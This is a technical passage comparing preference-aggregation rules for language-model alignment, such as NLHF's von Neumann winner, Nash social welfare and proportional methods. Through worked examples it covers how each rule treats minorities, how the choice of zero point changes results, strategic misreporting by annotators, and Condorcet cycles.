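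For example, suppose three voters rank the responses A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, B, A. B is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If the first voter claims to prefer C to B, then C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, each by two votes to one, and every response gets a probability of one third. If this voter values A at 1, B at 0.3 and C at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.3 to about 0.43. It would lower the expected utility of someone who values B at more than ½, because they would lose more from B's lower probability than they gained from A's higher one. In a large population, a single annotator can rarely change the result like this unless a vote is nearly tied, but an organised group could.

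Dishonestly giving the same answer every time also affects NLHF, including in the two-party case where NLHF maximises the sum. If party 2 always chooses E while party 1 answers honestly, L's share of the pooled vote falls from 55% to 46%, and NLHF switches from always giving L to always giving E. If party 1 responds by always choosing L, the vote ties and every lottery over L and E is a von Neumann winner.

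## What does a minority get under each rule?

A minority can get none of the responses, a share that matches its size, or most of them, depending on the rule and on how much its preferences overlap with the majority's. In the examples below, people always choose the response they value more, there is no KL penalty, and each group's weight in the Nash product equals its share of the population.

### Two groups with nothing in common

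In the earlier example, 51% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. The von Neumann winner always gives A, so the majority gets a utility of 1 and the minority gets 0.

For Nash social welfare, let $p$ be the probability of A. The majority's expected utility is then $p$ and the minority's is $1-p$, so the objective is $0.51\log p + 0.49\log(1-p)$. It is highest where its derivative is zero:

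$$\frac{0.51}{p} = \frac{0.49}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.51$$

Nash social welfare gives each response a probability equal to the share of people who want it. With a 51–49 split, moving from the von Neumann winner to this rule raises the minority's expected utility from 0 to 0.49 and lowers the majority's from 1 to 0.51. The average falls only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.5002.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a near-tie like this one to criticise both methods, because the output doesn't reflect the smaller group at all and a tiny change in opinion can switch the model from always giving A to always giving B. Sampling error can cause the same switch. With 1,000 comparisons, B would be ahead in the sample about a quarter of the time, and NLHF would then give the minority's response to everyone. A lottery that copied the sample's shares would typically be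 off by only a percentage point or two.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) responds to this sensitivity by optimising the worst case over a range of plausible population mixes. For example, suppose developers know only that between 49% and 53% of people prefer A to B. If a lottery gives A with probability $p$, its worst margin is $-0.06(1-p)$ against an opponent that always gives A, and $-0.02p$ against one that always gives B. The two are equal at $p = 0.75$, so the most robust lottery gives B a quarter of the time. But B's supporters get this quarter only because developers aren't sure who is in the majority. If the range were 50.5% to 53%, A would again get everything.

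### How the zero point changes the shares

The 51/49 lottery depends on a disliked response being worth exactly zero. If we add $C$ to everyone's utilities, the condition for the best $p$ becomes

$$\frac{0.51}{C+p} = \frac{0.49}{C+1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.51 + 0.02\,C$$

A's share therefore grows with $C$, even though nobody's preference between A and B changes. It reaches 1 at $C = 24.5$, where maximizing the product gives the minority as little as NLHF does.

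A constant of 24.5 is large compared with the difference of 1 between a liked and a disliked response, but smaller minorities lose their protection at much lower values of $C$. If the majority has share $w$, its response gets probability $w + (2w-1)C$, and the other response gets probability zero once $C$ reaches $(1-w)/(2w-1)$.

| Majority | Minority | $C$ at which the minority's response disappears |
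|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 24.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.125 |

An ordinary rating scale is enough to cause this. Suppose developers ask for ratings from one to five stars and use the number of stars as the utility. If everybody gives their preferred response five stars and the other response one star, the difference is 4 and the constant is 1, a quarter of the difference. The response preferred by a 10% minority then has a probability of zero. If the scale had run from zero to four, its probability would have been 10%.

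The choice of zero point can also give a minority much more than its share. If a refusal counts as zero and people value the response they like at 0.6 and the one they dislike at −0.4, then $C$ is −0.4 and the 10% minority gets its response 42% of the time. The product gives proportional shares only if the disliked response counts as zero.

### Adding a compromise

We can add a third response, K, which everyone in the 51/49 population values at $c$, between 0 and 1. The majority still ranks A first, so A beats both B and K by 51 to 49. The von Neumann winner is therefore A for every $c$ below 1. At $c = 0.99$, switching from A to K would lower the value to each majority member by 0.01 and raise it for each minority member by 0.99, but NLHF still gives A.

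Nash social welfare does take account of $c$. A policy maximises it if no response has an average utility ratio above 1 when compared with the policy. Against a policy that always gives K, A scores $0.51/c$ and B scores $0.49/c$, so always giving K is best when $c$ is at least 0.51. Against the 51/49 lottery, K scores

$$0.51\cdot\frac{c}{0.51} + 0.49\cdot\frac{c}{0.49} = 2c,$$

so that lottery is best as long as $c$ is at most 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.51, the best policy gives K at least 98% of the time and A otherwise.

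The zero point matters less here. If we add $C$ to all utilities, A's score against K becomes $(0.51 + C)/(c + C)$, which is still at most 1 exactly when $c$ is at least 0.51. Both groups get the same utility from K, so a small gain counts equally for every person, as in the utilitarian sum. A good compromise therefore protects the minority even if developers choose a zero point that would have left it with nothing if A and B were the only options.

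NLHF's result for K depends on people noticing tiny differences in value. Suppose instead that they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with $\eta = 10$, so they sometimes pick the response they value less. When $c$ is above about 0.62, enough members of the majority pick K over A by chance to cancel A's two-point lead. K is then the Condorcet winner, and NLHF always selects it. With a 60% majority, $c$ has to be above about 0.84. NLHF can therefore select a compromise if the majority values it nearly as much as its favourite, but a larger majority has to value it more.

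### Five people and three colours

In the colour example, where two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, the von Neumann winner always gives blue.

The rankings alone don't determine the Nash product, so suppose that everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at ½ and their last at 0. Green gets no probability, because moving it to red would benefit everyone. If red has probability $r$ and blue has the rest, the two red supporters each get $r$, and the three blue supporters each get $r/2 + (1-r) = 1 - r/2$. The best $r$ satisfies

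$$\frac{0.4}{r} = \frac{0.3}{1-r/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 0.8$$

Red therefore gets 80% and blue 20%, although only 40% of the people rank red first. The red supporters have an expected utility of 0.8 and the blue supporters 0.6.

Red does so well because the blue supporters like it fairly well, while the red supporters get nothing from blue. If the blue supporters valued red at $v$ instead of ½, red's probability would be $0.4/(1-v)$ until it reached 1 at $v = 0.6$. Up to that point, the blue supporters' expected utility would stay at 0.6. The red supporters would get all the benefit of the majority's greater tolerance for red, so it is hard to describe this outcome as merely protecting a minority.

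Adding a constant $C$ to everyone's utilities raises red's probability to $0.8 + 0.2C$, so red is certain once $C$ reaches 1. This helps the smaller group here because a larger constant makes maximizing the product more like maximizing the sum of utilities, and red has a higher average utility (0.7) than blue (0.6).

### Fair share and the core

The theory behind these shares comes from work on dividing public money and time, where "half the budget" or "half the evenings" plays the same mathematical role as a probability of one half. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) consider people who either like or dislike each outcome, and value a mixture by how often it gives them something they like. They discuss four guarantees, the first two of which Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Richard Stong had introduced earlier:

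- Individual fair share: each of $n$ people likes the outcome with probability at least $1/n$.
- Unanimous fair share: a fraction $\alpha$ of people with identical preferences likes the outcome with probability at least $\alpha$.
- Average fair share: if a fraction $\alpha$ of people all like some outcome, they like the result with probability at least $\alpha$ on average, even if they disagree about everything else.
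- Core fair share: no group with a fraction $\alpha$ of the people would do better by taking that fraction of the probability and using it as it wished, if it got nothing from the rest.

The von Neumann winner fails even individual fair share in the 51/49 population. Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash product meets all four.

The proof for the core takes only a few lines and also covers utilities between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\pi$ maximises the Nash product, but a group $S$ with share $\alpha$ prefers to use its share on another lottery $q$. Then $\alpha U_i(q) \ge U_i(\pi)$ for every member, with a strict inequality for at least one. Adding up the group's weighted utility ratios gives

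$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(\pi)} \;>\; \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i}{\alpha} = 1$$

The ratios of people outside the group can't be negative, so the total for the whole population is also above 1. But the test for the best policy requires a total of at most 1, so no such group exists.

Average fair share follows from the same test. If everyone in $S$ likes response $y$, then $\sum_{i \in S} w_i/U_i(\pi) \le 1$, so the members' harmonic mean utility is at least $\alpha$. Their ordinary average is at least as high as their harmonic mean, so it is also at least $\alpha$.

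Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, argue that the core is the right notion of fairness for public budgets, where the whole community shares what it pays for. They connect it to the Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person faces personal prices for public goods, at which everyone wants the same bundle. A Lindahl equilibrium is always in the core, and maximising the Nash product produces one when utilities add up across projects, as expected utilities do across responses.

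### Who pays for what?

Brandl and Brandt, whose 2020 theorem supports maximal lotteries, also helped to make the case for the Nash product in a different setting. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, study people who put their own money into a common pool. They prove that the product divides the pool in such a way that each person's money goes only to projects that the person values above zero. Each person's contribution to a project is proportional to the utility they get from it:

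$$\text{person } i\text{'s contribution to } y = w_i\,\frac{\pi(y)\,u_i(y)}{U_i(\pi)}$$

If we treat probability as money, the formula explains the result for the five people and three colours.

| | Budget | Spent on red | Spent on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red supporters | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Three blue supporters | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The blue supporters get 0.4 of their utility from red and 0.2 from blue, so two thirds of their budget goes to red. Letting them spend all of it on their favourite would amount to random dictatorship, the strategyproof rule that adopts a randomly drawn person's first choice. The table below compares the utilities under all three rules, with the majority's first.

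| Population | Von Neumann winner | Nash product | Random person's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49, no compromise | 1 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| 51/49, compromise worth 0.9 | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| Five people, three colours | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

Random dictatorship guarantees proportional shares without using preference intensities, but it never selects a compromise that nobody ranks first. When K is worth 0.9, everyone would be better off if the model always gave K. Brandl and colleagues prove in general that spending people's contributions only on their favourites conflicts with efficiency.

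### Why the product and not a similar rule?

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong showed in 2002 that, among rules that maximise a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i f(U_i)$, only the logarithm guarantees unanimous fair share. The isoelastic family gives an idea of why. When two groups with shares $w$ and $1-w$ want different responses and get nothing from each other's, the best probabilities satisfy

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

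where $\alpha$ is now the exponent of the family, not a group's share. For a 90/10 split, the results are:

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Majority's response | Minority's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 0 (Nash) | 90% | 10% |
| −1 | 75% | 25% |
| −∞ (worst-off group) | 50% | 50% |

An exponent above zero gives the minority less than its fair share, and one below zero does the same to the majority. The result also depends heavily on the weights. If developers weighted the two groups equally instead of by size, Nash's rule would also split the probability 50/50.

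### When the guarantees fail or say little

The zero point limits what the core guarantees. With $C = 24.5$ in the 51/49 population, the model always gives A, and B's supporters each get 24.5. The core guarantees them only 49% of the 25.5 they would get from B, or about 12.5, so the policy satisfies the guarantee even though they never get their preferred response.

The proof also requires a model that can mix responses. If it must give a single response to a single prompt, one of the two groups gets nothing and the guarantee fails. Choosing several items at once, such as the members of a committee, makes the question harder. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) starts from the fractional Nash solution and proves that a committee in the core exists for elections with at most eight voters, far fewer than a population of users.

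People can also gain by lying under the Nash product. If the blue supporters claim that red is worthless to them, red's probability falls from 80% to 40% and their true expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Switching to another fair and efficient rule wouldn't remove the problem. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2005 that no rule can be both efficient and immune to lying while guaranteeing everyone even an individual fair share.

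### Should 51% of people decide every answer?

The best argument for majority rule is that it gives everyone an equal vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when a majority prefers a response, the model should return it, and they cite Condorcet's view that an option that wins all its head-to-head votes is a consensus choice. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only deterministic rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie.

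The word "deterministic" matters, however, because a lottery that matches the vote shares also treats everyone equally. Each vote adds the same amount of probability to its response, whereas under majority rule a single vote changes nothing unless the count is nearly tied. Calling a response a "consensus" also overstates the agreement when 49% of people consider it worthless.

Majority rule gives more people what they want than a proportional lottery does. With a 75/25 split, always giving the majority's response satisfies 75% of people, while the lottery satisfies 62.5% on average ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). This is the largest gap possible with two groups. At 51/49, the gap is less than one percentage point, so this argument for majority rule is weakest when the groups are nearly equal and the choice between them is most arbitrary.

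Another argument for majority rule is that it doesn't require anyone to compare or trust intensities of preference. Developers don't need to know whether a person who rates a response at five stars benefits more than one who rates it at four, and no group gains by calling a tolerable response worthless. This is a serious advantage, given how much the zero point can change the Nash product's result. But random dictatorship doesn't use intensities either, so avoiding them doesn't justify giving the minority nothing. Developers need intensities mainly to judge whether a compromise is good enough to replace random dictatorship's lottery.

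The main argument for the product is that it leaves no sizeable group with nothing when developers set the zero point at the response that group dislikes. How much this matters depends on whether the same people keep losing. Under majority rule, everyone gets their preferred answer about half the time if a different 51% forms the majority on each question, but if the same 51% always votes together, it wins every question. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) therefore proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size over a whole sequence of prompts, which would let them take turns.

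Aziz and colleagues think fairness requires giving everyone some share in frequent, low-stakes decisions, but that in traditional elections a single outcome is best and randomising is a fallback. Many requests to a language model are of the first kind, such as those for a joke or a film recommendation. Requests for medical advice are not, and few people would want a model to choose a treatment by lottery.

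Proportional shares also raise the question of which preferences deserve one. If 5% of people want the model to say that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a proportional rule has the model say so 5% of the time. Under NLHF the model never says it, so nobody has to exclude that preference in this case. Zhong and colleagues assume that somebody has already decided which parties' preferences are admissible. Majority rule still requires that decision, because NLHF would always give the false answer if 51% of people wanted it.

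In Brandl and colleagues' setting, people contribute their own money, so they have an obvious claim to decide how it is spent. Annotators don't own any part of a model's output, so a claim to a proportional share of its answers has to rest on the idea that people affected by a shared system deserve some control over it.

### Making preference learning proportional

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to give groups proportional influence without computing a Nash product. Kim and colleagues do this using only pooled comparisons. Their starting point is that the share of people who rank a response first can't be larger than the share who prefer it in any head-to-head comparison. So they find each response's worst result,

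$$u(y) = \min_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y'),$$

and make its probability proportional to $u(y)$. In the 51/49 population without a compromise, this gives exactly 51% and 49%. In the colour example, the worst results are 0.4 for red, 0 for green and 0.6 for blue, so red gets 40% and blue gets 60%. With the compromise K, the three figures are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.49 for K, and each response gets about a third of the probability. This would be so whether K were worth 0.1 or 0.9, because the method has no information about intensity.

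Pooled comparisons don't always determine how many people rank each response first. Suppose there are $M$ responses and every pair ties. Any method that uses only these comparisons must give some response a probability of at most $1/M$. But the ties could arise because half the population ranks that response first and the other half has the exact opposite ranking. The response's proportional share would then be $1/2$, and it would get at most $2/M$ of that share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pooled comparisons can guarantee more than this. The limit is two thirds with three responses and 0.2% with a thousand.

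They also prove that no rule can always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one and always give some probability to every response that somebody ranks first. The 51/49 population shows this, since the first requirement gives B zero probability and the second gives it a positive probability. A parameter $\beta$ in their method controls the trade-off. At $\beta = 0$ the method is as proportional as possible, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a deterministic rule that chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

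In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and NLHF each beat a uniformly random choice about 77–78% of the time, but each gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. With $\beta = 0$, Kim and colleagues' method beat the random choice only about 60% of the time, but it gave every film that someone ranked first at least 49% of its proportional share, on average over repeated runs.

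The evidence from language models is weaker. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, was fine-tuned on simulated preferences among ten colours. The worst-represented colour got 8.8% of its proportional share, compared with zero under DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model), but the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. In a second test, on answer style, the worst-represented group got 50% of its share instead of 38%, with almost no loss in win rate. But GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the responses in the second test, so that test provides little evidence about real groups of people.

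*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if people vote three to two between two responses, the model should give them 60% and 40% of the time. An ordinary reward model can produce such shares if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences and the policy samples each response in proportion to the exponential of its reward, instead of always choosing the one with the highest reward. For the 51/49 vote, the reward gap of about 0.04 gives shares of 51% and 49%.

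When the formula doesn't fit, Xiao and colleagues divide people into subgroups that it does fit and average the subgroups' distributions, weighted by size. They prove that every such division gives the same result. For the five people and three colours, this method gives red 40% and blue 60%. Sampling from the ordinary reward scores of 1.55, 1.24 and 0 would give red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%, although nobody ranks green first. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating the target from how often annotators rank each response first, but they don't train a model this way.

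*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to choose a small set of rankings that represents a population's views proportionally. Developers could use these rankings to train several models instead of one. The paper proves that the set can match the population's pairwise preferences proportionally if those preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person prefers options closer to their favourite. Political answers that range from left to right might come close to this, but answers that differ in several ways might not.

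Serving each group separately avoids the conflict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* proposes a method that keeps a lottery for each named group and combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. Within each group, no fixed lottery can then beat the policy by much on average. In the 51/49 population, A's supporters could get A and B's supporters could get B, so everyone would have a utility of 1. However, the method needs a user's groups as input before the model answers, and it learns slowly about small groups. If developers sample 100,000 users, a group with 1% of the population supplies only about 1,000 of the comparisons.

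## What does each rule do when preferences form a cycle?

In the examples so far, everyone could rank the responses from best to worst, and only the majority votes formed cycles. Both rules give an answer in that case, but the answers can differ a great deal. One person's own choices can also form a cycle. Nash social welfare is then undefined, while the von Neumann winner still exists.

### A cycle within one person's choices

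Suppose someone compares three drafts of an answer, each slightly longer and more accurate than the last. They prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, because the extra accuracy seems worth a few more words. But they prefer the first to the third, because the third is far too long. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported similar cycles in 1969 experiments, and Zhong and colleagues cite his work as a reason not to rely on reward functions alone.

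No set of utilities fits these choices, for the same reason that no reward model can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. A reward model fitted to them anyway would give all three drafts the same score, because each draft wins one comparison and loses one. Nash social welfare would then treat this person as indifferent, and their choices would not affect which draft the policy gives.

Computing the von Neumann winner requires only a margin for each pair of responses. Zhong and colleagues estimate these margins for each party and average them, giving every party equal weight. They then subtract an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger when some party has rarely compared a pair, and solve the resulting game. They prove that no lottery beats the result by more than a small margin, and that four times as much data roughly halves this bound. The proof doesn't assume that anyone's choices are consistent.

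However, their guarantee against unanimously disliked responses requires consistent parties. Say that A dominates B if every party prefers A to B. If the parties are consistent, each then does at least as well with A as with B against any third response. Moving B's probability to A would never make a lottery do worse against any response, and it would do better against B itself. If a von Neumann winner gave B any probability, the changed lottery would beat it, but no lottery can beat a von Neumann winner. With limited data, Zhong and colleagues can only prove that dominated responses get low probability, and halving their bound on that probability takes about 16 times as much data.

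An example with three people shows how cyclic choices break the guarantee.

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | C | C |
| Person 2 | A | B | C |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Person 1's preferences are consistent, but those of persons 2 and 3 form a cycle. Everyone prefers A to B and everyone prefers C to A, so C is the only response that no other response dominates. The margins are 1 for A over B, 1/3 for B over C and 1 for C over A, and the von Neumann winner gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The model gives one of the dominated responses, A or B, with probability 4/7. Always giving C would avoid this, but two of the three people prefer B to C, so the lottery isn't obviously a mistake.

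### One chooser or several?

A single chooser's preferences can form a cycle in the same way a group's can, when several consistent orderings are combined. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies language models that compare the same items repeatedly and sometimes choose in a circle. It explains these cycles by attributing each choice to one of several consistent orderings, and shows how to recover those orderings from the pooled results.

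Zhong and colleagues allow a party to be a group with several annotators, so a party's comparisons can also form a cycle because its members disagree. Developers can then divide the party into smaller ones with consistent preferences, and Nash social welfare is defined again. This doesn't help with a person who makes the same cyclic choices every time.

### An uneven cycle

From here on, everyone has a consistent ranking and, unless stated otherwise, always chooses the response they prefer. Suppose the responses are three colours, which 40% of people rank red > blue > green, 35% rank green > red > blue, and 25% rank blue > green > red. Red beats blue by 75% to 25%, blue beats green by 65% to 35%, and green beats red by 60% to 40%. The margins are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

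In a three-way cycle, the von Neumann winner gives every response some probability and ties with each of them:

- Against red: $0.2\,p(G) = 0.5\,p(B)$
- Against blue: $0.5\,p(R) = 0.3\,p(G)$
- Against green: $0.3\,p(B) = 0.2\,p(R)$

The solution is 30% red, 20% blue and 50% green.

For Nash social welfare, suppose that everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at ½ and their last at 0. Each colour is the first choice of one group, the second of another and the last of the third, so the three groups' utilities from any colour add up to 1.5. A lottery can only change how the groups share this total. With each group weighted by its size, the product of the groups' utilities is largest when those utilities are proportional to their sizes, which requires a lottery of 48.3% red, 23.3% blue and 28.3% green.

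| Group | Share of people | Von Neumann winner: favourite | Von Neumann winner: expected utility | Nash: favourite | Nash: expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, B, G | 40% | 30% | 0.40 | 48.3% | 0.60 |
| G, R, B | 35% | 50% | 0.65 | 28.3% | 0.525 |
| B, G, R | 25% | 20% | 0.45 | 23.3% | 0.375 |

Under the von Neumann winner, the largest group has the lowest expected utility. The smallest group does slightly better than under Nash social welfare, but the 35% group gains the most.

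This happens because each colour's probability depends on the margin between the other two. Green gets 50% because red beats blue by 0.5, and that margin is large because only the 25% group, which ranks green second, prefers blue to red. A response in this kind of cycle gets a probability of one minus twice the share of people who rank it second. Green gets half the probability partly because few people rank it second, even though 40% rank it last.

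The same formula gives each group's expected utility under the von Neumann winner. For the group that ranks red first, it is

$$U_{RBG} = \tfrac12 + w_{BGR} - w_{GRB} = 0.5 + 0.25 - 0.35 = 0.40,$$

where each $w$ is a group's share of the population. The group's own size doesn't appear. If it grew from 40% to 48% by drawing equally from the other two, its expected utility would still be 0.40. Once it passed 50%, red would become the Condorcet winner and the group's expected utility would jump to 1. Under Nash social welfare, its expected utility would rise steadily, from 0.60 at 40% of the population to about 0.75 at 50%.

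### The same cycle with different intensities

If the three groups are equally large, both rules give each colour a probability of one third, and every group has an expected utility of ½. In a second case, only the values people place on their second choices change. The group that ranks the colours R, B, G values blue at 0.9, while the other two groups value their second choices at 0.1.

The von Neumann winner stays at one third each, because nobody has changed their choice between any two colours. Nash social welfare moves to about 65% blue, 35% green and no red.

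| Group | Value of second choice | Expected utility: von Neumann winner | Expected utility: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, B, G | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| G, R, B | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| B, G, R | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Red gets no probability even though a third of people rank it first, because those people like blue nearly as much and nobody else gets more than 0.1 from red. Compared with the equal lottery, two groups lose a little and the third gains a lot, which raises the geometric mean from 0.44 to 0.52. Both losing groups could reasonably complain. Red's supporters never get their favourite because they are easy to please, which is also why the blue supporters lost out in the earlier five-person example.

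The von Neumann winner depends on how strongly people hold their preferences if their choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with $\eta = 10$, some people in the first two groups choose blue over red by chance, because they value the two colours almost equally. People in the third group almost never choose red over blue by chance. Blue then beats red by about 51% to 49%, so the cycle disappears, NLHF always gives blue, and the group that ranks green first gets nothing.

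### How likely are cycles in theory?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use cycles to argue against reward models and for NLHF. They assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of the responses and that no majority vote ties. They say a reward model captures the group's preferences if, of any two responses, it gives the higher score to the one a majority prefers. They prove that such a model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

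The theorem depends only on the order of the scores, so when there is a cycle it rules out every kind of single score, not just those that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. But a group without a cycle may still get the wrong reward model. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, there was no cycle, yet fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices still put red above blue.

Checking every set of three responses is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three responses.

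With three responses, Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. For more than three responses, they use the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight and generates each annotator's ranking by drawing responses one at a time, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. They prove that, for a fixed number of annotators (at least three) and weights within fixed limits, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

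With three annotators and equal weights, for example, any set of three responses has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. A list of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate sets of three, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%.

A cycle among some of the responses need not affect NLHF. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so NLHF always gives the fourth. They prove that, without ties, NLHF mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If a policy always gave a response that wasn't the Condorcet winner, some other response would beat it.

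They then estimate how likely a Condorcet winner is. With $m$ annotators and $n$ responses, the probability is of the order

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half of $m$ rounded up. It falls like $1/\sqrt n$ with three annotators and almost like $1/n$ with many. Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured in 1968 that this probability goes to zero when all rankings are equally likely, Robert May proved it in 1971, and Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate for odd numbers of voters in 2022. Liu and colleagues extend the rate to unequal weights. They also show that the probability still goes to zero if nearly half the annotators have arbitrary rankings, as long as the others follow the Luce model.

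These results depend on keeping the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows without limit. Suppose one response has 99 times the weight of each of its 10,000 rivals, so that each annotator prefers it to any one rival with 99% probability. With three annotators, an average of about three rivals will beat it because two annotators happen to rank them higher. With a thousand annotators, a rival would practically never beat it.

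Under the Luce model, a person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log \lambda$. In a very large population that follows the model, a reward model therefore fits the preferences perfectly and there is no cycle. If a single response has the highest weight, NLHF always gives that response. The cycles in these theorems come from chance differences among a few annotators, not from lasting disagreements in society. That weakens the case against reward models considerably, though real populations may contain disagreements that the Luce model leaves out. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses grow together.

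### Does mixing protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues argue that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without an added penalty because it usually mixes responses under their model. Fully optimised RLHF, they say, tends to give the same response every time. The uneven cycle gives some support to this contrast. Red wins the most comparisons in total, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always give red, and the 25% group would get nothing. Under NLHF, no group's expected utility is below 0.40.

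But mixing doesn't give groups influence in proportion to their size. In the uneven cycle, the 40% group's favourite appears 30% of the time, while the 35% group's favourite appears 50% of the time. Picking a colour uniformly at random would give each group an expected utility of ½, so the largest and smallest groups are both worse off under the von Neumann winner.

The von Neumann winner can also leave a minority's preferred response out of the mixture altogether. Suppose three groups, each 30% of the population, rank red, blue and green so that majority preferences form a cycle. The remaining 10% value only a fourth response, S, which everyone else values at zero. S loses to every colour by 90% to 10%, so the von Neumann winner gives each colour one third of the time and never gives S. If each of the three groups has utilities of 1, ½ and 0 for the colours, Nash social welfare gives each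 colour 30% of the time and S 10%. NLHF mixes the colours because the majority can't agree on one, which doesn't help the people who want S.

NLHF can give zero probability even to a response in the leading cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle, each beating the next, but the only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero. The fourth beats one of the other three by two to one but loses to the other two by the same margin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NLHF can overlook some preferences in this way and call for refined methods. They add that developers usually stop training before it converges, so RLHF in practice tends to lose only part of its diversity.

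### How common are cycles in real data?

Elections give the best evidence on how often majority preferences form a cycle. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, as did 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one. Not all the remaining polls contain a cycle, because a tie for first place can also prevent a Condorcet winner.

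*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analyzes a collection that includes sports results and city rankings as well as political votes. Of these elections, 86% have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that ties with at least one rival but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option. A chain in which each option loses to the next must eventually repeat an option, so these elections all contain a cycle. Among the city rankings, 37% have a Condorcet winner, 28% have only an unbeaten option with ties, and the remaining 35% have neither, so they must contain a cycle.

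These figures suggest that cycles are rare in political elections but can be common elsewhere. Responses from a language model differ in accuracy, length, tone and political slant, so elections with a few well-known candidates may be a poor guide to how often preferences between responses form cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between AI models in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It checks every set of three measures from a list of six and finds at least one cycle in 51 subjects. Since one cycle is enough to count a subject, this doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic. The measures also don't represent people, but someone who prefers whichever response is better on more criteria could have cyclic preferences for the same reason.

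There is much less evidence about cycles among people who compare language-model responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns as often present in varied human feedback, but it cites Tversky's psychological research and the NLHF paper. Munos and colleagues construct a cycle using hypothetical people, so their example doesn't show how often cycles happen. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) compiled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but they checked the transitivity of AI judges rather than people. The frequency of cycles matters for computation as well as fairness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* notes that the number of calculations in standard pairwise models grows with the square of the number of responses. Ranking 100 responses takes 4,950 pairwise comparisons, while a reward model needs only 100 scores.

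Measuring how often cycles occur would require many people to compare the same three responses in all three pairs. Close votes are especially difficult because it takes about 10,000 comparisons to distinguish a 51% majority from a tie by two standard errors. With fewer comparisons, sampling error can create a cycle that doesn't exist in the population or hide one that does.

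## When does each rule randomise its output, and why?

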